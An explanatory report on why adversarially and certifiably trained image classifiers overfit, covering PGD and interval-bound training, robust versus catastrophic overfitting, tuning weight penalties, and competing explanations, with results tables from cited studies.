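# Overfitting in adversarially and certifiably trained networks, and tuning regularisation until training and validation performance match

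## What do adversarial training, certified training and overfitting mean?

Adversarial training and certified training are two ways of making a neural network resistant to small malicious changes in its input. Such networks often overfit, meaning they do much better on the data they learned from than on new data, and the difference is usually larger than in ordinary training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) met this problem in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, when they trained networks with the settings published in earlier papers. They penalised large weights and raised the penalty until performance on the training data and on held-out data roughly matched.

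### Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs, to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ exp(wrong score − right score)), with the sum taken over all the wrong classes. It is near zero when the right class scores far above the others and large when a wrong class scores higher.

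Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's answer, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fooled GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with a change of 0.007 per input value, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The figure fell to 17.9% when they used an early form of adversarial training, in which they trained the same kind of network on altered images as well as clean ones.

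The limit on the change is called the perturbation radius, ε. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual 0–255 scale can change to anything from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image can independently change by as much. The allowed images therefore fill a box around the original. This kind of limit is called ℓ∞, and all the certified training methods in Mao and colleagues' benchmark use it.

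Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over weights θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over changes δ within ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to an image x with label y that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over images. With cross-entropy, if the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), no allowed change can make the network score a wrong class above the right one.

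Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at every training step for a network of useful size, so adversarial and certified training use different substitutes for it.

### A lower bound from attacks, an upper bound from intervals

Adversarial training puts an attack there, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value. It then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips whatever has left the box back to the edge:

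x ← clip(x + step × sign(gradient of the loss))

The attack stops after several steps. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

PGD always returns an allowed image, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. How close that bound is has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that gradient methods would be unlikely to do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that they do at least sometimes. In its example, a small network still classified a handwritten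 eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts, but exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) instead. IBP does not search for a bad point. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer, such that no allowed input can push the neuron outside them. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network,

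y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1],

where ReLU is the common operation that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is smallest at −1 − 1 = −2 and largest at 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval is [−2, 2].
2. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends. ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2, which gives [0, 2].
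3. Subtraction from 2 swaps the ends: 2 − 2 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. The interval for y is again [0, 2].

So y is at least 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. If y were the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival, the rival could at most tie, at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. The calculation is hardly harder in a real layer. Each interval is written as a centre and a radius, and the layer transforms the centres as usual and multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights. The whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

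The toy network also shows how an attack can miss the minimum. Suppose PGD tries to minimise y. If it starts where x₁ + x₂ is positive, it raises both inputs until it reaches the corner, where y = 0. If it starts where the sum is negative, ReLU outputs zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack stays at y = 2. This happens in half of the square, which is one reason to use random restarts.

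The interval is exact here, but in larger networks it rarely is, because IBP treats neurons as though each could reach its extreme regardless of the others. For example, if two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + 1) and each ranges over [0, 2], their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere in [−2, 2]. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP cannot prove this because its bounds allow the wrong class to lead by 0.6.

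For training, IBP gives the right class its lowest possible score and every wrong class its highest, and enters these into the cross-entropy. No allowed image can do worse. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, set out the resulting order, which holds for every image:

attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

Training on the IBP loss alone yields networks that are easy to certify but markedly less accurate on ordinary images. Tighter bounds have so far mostly produced worse networks, and Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a harder optimisation problem. The leading methods instead keep IBP's crude intervals and combine them with adversarial attacks. For the two methods most relevant here, this report uses the notation of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*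 (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs PGD to find a damaging point and then propagates intervals only for a small box around it, whose radius is a share τ of the full one. It first shifts the centre of that box, where necessary, so that the box stays inside the allowed region:

SABR loss = IBP loss on the box of radius τε around the shifted point x′

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and takes a weighted sum:

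MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss

Setting τ or α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives plain IBP training. Good values can be close to 0. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mao and colleagues settled on α = 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at radius 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the IBP term but replaces the attack term with one that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained teacher.

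SABR and MTL-IBP fall between the two extremes, and neither guarantees an upper bound on the worst loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and any proof has to come from a separate program run after training.

### Three accuracies and a slow verifier

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and robust error is 100% minus adversarial accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct for every perturbation within the radius.

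Certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy at the same radius on the same images. If a sound verifier proves that no allowed change to an image alters the network's correct answer, no attack can find such a change, so the image also counts towards adversarial accuracy. But an image that survives an attack may not be certified, either because the attack was too weak to find a change that works or because the network is robust there but the verifier could not prove it. The true share of robust images therefore lies between the two figures.

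Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 show how far apart they can be:

| Training method | Natural accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial training) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |

The "about 0" figure comes from a test on ten images, in which the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each and certified none. For MTL-IBP, the attack fails on about 3.3% of the images but the verifier cannot certify them. For the PGD network, the same is true of most of the 72%. The PGD network may be robust on many of these images, but nobody can show that it is.

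A verifier is complete if, with unlimited time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. IBP on its own is incomplete, since a loose interval can fail to settle a case. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which starts by computing quick bounds. If these don't settle the case and no attack succeeds, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every branch. In the toy network one split is enough. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, y is 2. Otherwise y is 2 − x₁ − x₂, which cannot fall below 0.

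*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verification can be slow because a network with n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ sub-problems. The aircraft-collision networks in the paper's experiments had only 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Good bounds prune most of these sub-problems, but verifiers still run with a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a method that is complete in principle is no longer complete under such a limit. The annual verification contest still sets a limit for each problem, and a timeout earns no points. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound propagation with branch and bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP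 2026)*).

Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as the network, and the choice of verifier can make a large difference. For the MTL-IBP network in the table, Mao and colleagues certified 0.62% of images with IBP alone and 64.41% with branch and bound.

### Two senses of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns features of its training data that do not hold in new data. Researchers use "overfitting" to describe two different observations about robust networks.

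A generalisation gap is performance on the training data minus performance on unseen data. A network with 90% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 50% on new ones has a gap of 40 points. Both figures must use the same measure. Natural accuracy on training images minus adversarial accuracy on new ones would also be large, but much of the difference would reflect how hard it is to resist attacks on any images.

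Rice and colleagues use the term "robust overfitting" for when further adversarial training keeps improving adversarial accuracy on the training data but lowers it on unseen data. In ordinary deep learning, performance on unseen data usually keeps improving or at least holds steady, so it is common practice to train for as long as possible. With adversarial training, however, they found robust overfitting on several standard image datasets.

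Robust overfitting always widens the gap between adversarial accuracy on training images and on new ones, but the gap can also widen without it. Suppose that, over the second half of training, adversarial accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the training images and from 50% to 52% on new ones. The gap has grown from 10 points to 28, but neither accuracy has fallen, and stopping early would have been a mistake. If accuracy on new images had instead dropped to 45%, the gap would be even wider and the network would show robust overfitting.

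### Weight penalties and held-out data

A classical remedy for overfitting is to add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. An L1 penalty adds λ × Σ|w|, where Σ|w| is the sum of the weights' absolute values and the multiplier λ is the L1 weight. An L2 penalty, commonly called weight decay, adds a multiple of Σw², the sum of the squared weights. Both penalties usually don't include the constants that layers add to their outputs.

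L1 and L2 penalties act differently on small weights. An L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero with a strength proportional to the weight's size, so it pulls a weight of 0.01 a hundredth as hard as a weight of 1. As a result, small weights shrink ever more slowly and seldom reach zero. An L1 penalty pulls all nonzero weights with the same strength, λ, so a weight that does little to reduce the loss ends up at or near zero. L1 penalties therefore tend to produce sparse networks, in which many connections have little or no effect.

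λ cannot be chosen by how well the network fits the training data, because a penalty only gets in the way of that fit, so the best value would always be λ = 0. Practitioners therefore usually split the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose settings such as λ or when to stop training, and the test set to compute the final score. The test set should not influence any choice, because picking the setting that happens to do best on it inflates the score.

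Work on robust networks has not always kept to this. Rice and colleagues object to the habit of using test scores to choose when to stop training. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set, and the network they picked that way came within 0.2 percentage points of the best test result. Mao and colleagues follow the custom in certified training, fitting their networks on the training set and certifying them on what they call the validation set. They describe no third set, so the images that guided the choice of λ seem to have supplied the final scores too, which may make those scores slightly too high.

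## How much more do adversarially trained networks overfit than ordinary ones?

On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap of an adversarially trained network can be roughly ten times that of an ordinary one. In figures quoted in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018), a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, trained with PGD reached about 96% adversarial accuracy on its training images but only 47% on test images, a gap of 49 points.

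They call this "significantly larger" than the gap in ordinary training but don't give a number for comparison. The gap can't exceed the test error rate, because training accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ordinarily trained ResNets misclassify about 5% of CIFAR-10's test images, so their gap is at most about 5 points.

This compares natural accuracy in one network with adversarial accuracy in another, and high adversarial accuracy is harder to achieve. But that difficulty alone does not explain the large gap. If the task were simply too hard, the adversarially trained network would also do badly on its training images, and it classified 96% of them correctly.

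The two measures also differ within a single network. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a large ResNet on CIFAR-10 that ended with 13.4% natural error on the test images, so its natural gap was at most 13.4 points. Under attack, it classified only 48.6% of the test images correctly, close to the 47% that Yin and colleagues quote.

### Best and final test error

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting by saving copies of their networks (checkpoints) throughout training and comparing the best checkpoint with the final one. The best checkpoint usually came well before the end of training.

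Their standard schedule ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They used this schedule for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they started the learning rate at 0.01 instead. They used the ten-step PGD attack described earlier for both training and testing.

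ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, required too much computation for the same approach, so Rice and colleagues took 50-layer ResNets that another group had already trained adversarially and trained them further, using a five-step attack at radius 4/255.

| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, final (%) | Natural error, best checkpoint (%) | Natural error, final (%) |
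|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

All figures are for test images. "Best" means the checkpoint with the lowest robust error, and "final" means the average over the last five epochs. Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test score, but their validation-set experiment suggests that this understates its error by only a fraction of a point.

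On CIFAR-10, the network's adversarial accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6%, a loss of about a seventh. Its natural error also fell slightly over the same epochs, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The same happened on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Someone who watched only natural accuracy would have continued training and kept the less robust network.

But the decline explains only part of the gap. If the CIFAR-10 network had kept its best adversarial accuracy, it would have scored 8.2 points higher on the test images, much less than the 49 points between training and testing in the figures Yin and colleagues quote. Most of that gap seems to be progress on the training images that never carried over to new ones, rather than robustness the network gained and then lost.

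The ImageNet result is the most dramatic but the least reliable. Further training first reduced the downloaded network's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7%, but the error then climbed, averaging 85.5% over the last five epochs. The standard deviation over those epochs was almost 9 points, compared with about 0.4 on the other datasets. Natural error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the network was getting worse at the task as a whole. Rice and colleagues had no training log for the original network and couldn't establish how long it had been trained or on what schedule.

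They also repeated the experiments with an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the total change to an image rather than the change to each value. Robust error rose by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100 and 31.8 on ImageNet. The decline is therefore not limited to ℓ∞ attacks, although it was milder under ℓ2 on the three sets of small images.

### The first drop in the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, robust test error falls sharply just after epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops. It reaches its lowest value and then starts to rise, while robust training error keeps falling.

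Robust overfitting also occurs without a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues found it in a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, under four gentler schedules. One lowered the learning rate in small steps over 500 epochs, another lowered it in a straight line between epochs 100 and 150, a third followed a cosine curve, and a fourth raised the rate and then lowered it again. These schedules mainly smoothed the learning curve, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as the one that followed the sudden drop.

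Changing the details of the learning rate drop made little difference either. With the standard schedule, the smaller network's best robust error was 46.7%. Moving the drop to between epochs 60 and 90 gave 46.9% to 47.4%. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the best result to 46.0%, but the error still rose afterwards. When the rate fell only to 0.05, the best result was 49.3%.

So the drop in learning rate leads to both the best checkpoint and the start of the decline. A plausible explanation is that large updates keep the weights from fitting fine details of the training images, and small updates let them do so. At first this improves performance on new images too, but the details left to fit are increasingly ones that new images don't share.

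Two of the other experiments fit this account. On SVHN, where the learning rate was already 0.01 at the start, robust overfitting began before any drop. Rice and colleagues concluded that the rate had started below the threshold at which the problem appears. Their ImageNet network for ℓ2 attacks changed little during further training until they cut its learning rate to 0.001, after which it deteriorated. Robust overfitting seems to depend on a low learning rate, whether or not the rate falls suddenly.

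### The TRADES replication

The decline had also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how much an attack changes the network's output. Its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 looked like a substantial advance over plain PGD training.

Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code on their own 200-epoch schedule. Robust error rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end, so TRADES also overfit. They then tested the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as Zhang and colleagues. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result.

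Much of TRADES's apparent improvement over PGD training came from when training stopped. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with the first learning-rate drop at epoch 75, but the released code stops after epoch 76. In the replication, the checkpoint just after the drop was the best of all 100. The original comparison was therefore between a TRADES network stopped near its best performance and a PGD network trained to the end.

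Rice and colleagues tried TRADES with two schedules and two architectures, and three of the four combinations showed clear robust overfitting. The exception was the smaller network on the shorter schedule. They attribute this to both the network's limited capacity and training ending early. A training curve that never declines may therefore only mean that the run was too short.

### Why wider networks help but still decline

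If overfitting came simply from having too many weights, a smaller network should avoid it. Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with different numbers of channels in each layer. A width factor of 10, used for the CIFAR-10 row in the table, means ten times as many channels as in the basic design.

At width factor 10, robust test error rose from 43.2% at the best checkpoint to 51.4% at the end of training. At width factor 20, the largest that could be run, it rose from 41.8% to 48.8%. The wider network had lower error at both checkpoints but still lost 7 percentage points of robust accuracy between them.

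As width increased across the series, the final error first fell, then rose, and then fell again. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in ordinary training, where it helps to explain why very large networks generalise well. Extra training did not eventually help in the same way, although it is often thought of as another way to make a model more complex. At every width, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error fitted the training images less well than the final network did.

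*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) suggests why width and training time have such different effects. Lee and Chung looked for CIFAR-10 training images that a given architecture can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their best checkpoints. Of the 50,000 training images, all 60 networks misclassified 5,217 for an 18-layer ResNet and 1,697 for a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width factor 10.

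A larger network can thus learn general features for more of the training images, which improves its results on new ones. But it still can't do this for some images, and when training continues past the best checkpoint, it can only fit those by memorising them. Lee and Chung argue that this memorising is the main cause of robust overfitting. On their account, a wider network has less to memorise, but training still pushes it to memorise what remains.

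### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Ten-step PGD makes training slow because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Fast adversarial training takes a single step instead. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every input value by the full radius.

Networks trained against a one-step attack can fail abruptly. This is called catastrophic overfitting, and it is distinct from robust overfitting. In an experiment by Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, adversarial accuracy dropped to nearly zero. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, attribute such failures to the network adapting too much to the attacks it meets in training. It learns to withstand the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones.

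Rice and colleagues suggest distinguishing catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by running a stronger attack on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD succeeds even on those images, because the network's robustness to a weak attack doesn't generalise to a strong one. Robust overfitting is a failure to generalise to new images, so it shows only on images the network hasn't seen.

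The two also differ in their generalisation gap. A network that has overfitted catastrophically may have close to zero accuracy against PGD on both training and test images, so its gap is also close to zero.

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the recommended step of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting, so they reduced it to 7/255. This prevented the sudden collapse, but robust test error still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%. With a shorter schedule of 50 epochs, they ended at 53.2% without this rise, but robust overfitting returned when the schedule had too many epochs.

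Catastrophic overfitting is still a practical problem. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong one-step method avoided it in only about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

### Robust overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements show that robust overfitting persists. Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found its best checkpoint at epoch 108, again soon after the usual first learning-rate drop. Lee and Chung trained the same kind of network with ten random seeds, using both PGD and TRADES. They sorted the test images by whether the best and last checkpoints each withstood a 20-step attack. The totals below are calculated from their counts.

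| Study | Training method | Radius | Adversarial accuracy, best (%) | Adversarial accuracy, final (%) | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PGD | 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 |
| Wei and colleagues | PGD | 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 |
| Wei and colleagues | PGD | 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| Lee and Chung | PGD | 8/255 | 44.6 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
| Lee and Chung | TRADES | 8/255 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 3.6 |

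These declines are somewhat smaller than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but they used a larger network and different attacks, so the table can't show whether the problem has eased. The table does complicate the explanation based on unlearnable images. The 18-layer ResNet has about three times as many of these images as the Wide ResNet, yet its decline is no larger, so their number alone evidently doesn't determine how much robustness a network loses.

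Robust overfitting also depends on the radius. Wei and colleagues report that it is much less pronounced at 2/255 and grows as the radius increases to 8/255. Lee and Chung's count of unlearnable images is consistent with this, falling from 5,217 to 38 when the radius is reduced to 2/255. Above 8/255, Wei and colleagues report that overfitting eases again, and the loss of robustness does get smaller in percentage points. But the networks also have less robustness to lose at those radii, and each of the three networks in the table lost between 10% and 12% of its peak robustness.

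The net decline also combines losses on some images with smaller gains on others. In Lee and Chung's PGD runs, the network lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images between the best and the last checkpoint and gained it on 3.3%. With TRADES, it lost robustness on 7.3% and gained it on 3.7%. The last checkpoint still correctly classified the unaltered versions of more than 95% of the images on which it had lost robustness, but a small change was now enough to make it misclassify them. This would explain why natural accuracy is such a poor warning sign.

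Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily help. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the same decline in a method that guards against shifts in the whole distribution of images, not just separate changes to each image. The paper attributes the decline to the method ignoring statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the population it comes from.

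Many researchers now work around the problem. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report every run from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against ten-step PGD. Others still treat stable accuracy at the end of training as an achievement. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) presents the small difference between its best and final checkpoints as evidence that its method reduces overfitting.

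There is less evidence for newer architectures. Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They found the same change in the features it relied on as in their ResNets, but did not report how much adversarial accuracy it lost. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its training data perfectly under attack and still have a small robust test error, provided the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation is small enough. A perfect fit to the training data therefore need not be harmful in principle, though a two-layer model is much simpler than the transformers used in practice.

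These studies also don't show how much the most robust networks overfit. One of the teachers in Lee and Chung's experiments is a 94-layer Wide ResNet with 73.7% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, far above anything in the table. They downloaded its finished weights, so they couldn't look for a decline during training.

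## Why does robust training overfit more than standard training?

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. Some proposals address the generalisation gap, which is large even at the best checkpoint. Others address robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on held-out data after that checkpoint. A proposal that explains one well may not explain the other at all.

### Robustness can require many more examples

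The oldest explanation is that the training sets are too small. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that even in a very simple problem, achieving robust accuracy can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, and that the difference grows with the number of features.

Their problem has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and examples with d features each. An example x with label y is

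x = y × θ + noise

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know. Its length is √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise is independent in every feature and much larger, with a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single feature therefore reveals little about the class, but there are many features to combine.

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier, and predicts the class of a new example x from the sign of w·x. This works because the signal adds up over all the features while the noise largely cancels out.

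The attacker moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling and lower the score by ε × Σ|w|. An L1 penalty acts on the same sum, Σ|w|. When w comes from one example, most of that sum is noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, the entries of θ are all +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The score of a new positive example then averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare without an attack. But Σ|w| is about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200. That cancels the average score, and the classifier gets roughly half of new examples wrong. Averaging four training examples instead of one removes much of the noise in w. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier still classifies more than 99% of new examples correctly.

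Schmidt and colleagues show that, for a perturbation radius ε of up to 1/4, averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. When ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough. For a fixed ε, the number of examples required for robustness therefore grows with √d, while the number required for ordinary accuracy stays constant.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, barely better than guessing. The proof draws θ at random. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z with small entries. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples scatter around z and negative ones around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from the positive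 examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then scatter around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, and the class only makes one value slightly more likely than the other. An attack smaller than 1 can't change a feature's sign, so a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 is robust after a single example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is unusually easy. Their adversarially trained network reached about 90% adversarial accuracy there with only a small gap. Adding a layer that approximates this rounding reduced the number of images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

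They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network needed considerably more images to reach any given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, natural accuracy levelled off well before adversarial accuracy did.

This is good evidence that small datasets contribute to the gap, but it doesn't explain why robustness declines as training continues. The theorems set limits on what anyone can learn from n examples, however long they train. A CIFAR-10 network trains on the same 50,000 images at epoch 200 as at epoch 100, yet it is less robust at epoch 200.

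### Memorising one-hot labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to the right class and 0% to every other. Adversarial training pushes the network to match these labels even on the most damaging altered images the attack can find. If a picture of a cat already looks somewhat like a dog, complete confidence may be wrong once an attacker has altered it. The label is correct, but in adversarial training it acts like a noisy one. On this account, the network learns the easy images first and later memorises the hard ones, which reduces its robustness on new images.

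Networks can memorise in this way. Dong, Xu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that there was nothing general to learn. A large Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did little to prevent this.

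PGD training failed to learn the random labels, seemingly because of unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity. It succeeded when the researchers started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually replaced it with the attack loss.

Two observations support their focus on hard images. Robust overfitting did not occur at small radii, where even the worst allowed change leaves most images clearly in their class. The hard images were also largely the same across networks. When Dong, Xu and colleagues ranked the training images by adversarial loss in two networks with different random seeds, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

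To test the idea, they used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. If the network's predictions for an image have long had low confidence, the penalty discourages a sudden jump to high confidence.

With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training peaked at 52.6% adversarial accuracy and ended at 44.9%. With temporal ensembling, it peaked at 55.8% and ended at 54.8%. On SVHN, temporal ensembling reduced the decline from peak to final accuracy from 7.5 points to 0.7.

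So discouraging overconfidence removed most of the decline and also improved the best result. That doesn't prove one-hot labels are the cause, since many ways of restraining the network might have the same effect. Label smoothing, which replaces every one-hot label with a slightly less certain one, is a more direct test. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' comparison, a network trained this way still lost 4.8 points. Softening all the labels equally evidently isn't enough, and the benefit seems to come from restraining the network on particular images.

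### Images the attack no longer troubles

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* that images with a small loss cause the decline. They disagree with the memorisation account, which they describe as attributing the decline to images with a large loss.

They first trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 10/255. At small radii there was no robust overfitting, and most training images had a small loss under attack. At larger radii, where robust overfitting occurred, many images had small losses and many had large ones. Either group could have caused the overfitting, so they tried removing each one at radius 8/255.

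Removing large-loss images at about epoch 100, before the decline began, did not prevent the decline, but leaving out small-loss images from the start of training did. Most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack no longer seriously challenges it on some images, and further training on these images does harm.

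Leaving images out wastes data, so they developed a method that keeps every image but intervenes on those whose loss falls below 1.5. They tried two versions. Loss scaling multiplies an image's loss to bring it back up to 1.5, which amounts to a higher learning rate for that image. Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on these images, then computes the update from the shifted weights.

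| Training method | PGD accuracy, best (%) | PGD accuracy, final (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| With loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| With weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with a 20-step PGD attack. Weight perturbation nearly eliminated the decline and made the network more robust. Loss scaling also eliminated the decline, and the network appears highly robust against PGD, but under AutoAttack it is far less robust than one trained in the ordinary way. Yu and colleagues knew of this weakness and used loss scaling only to test their explanation. Even so, the result shows that eliminating robust overfitting can leave a network much less robust.

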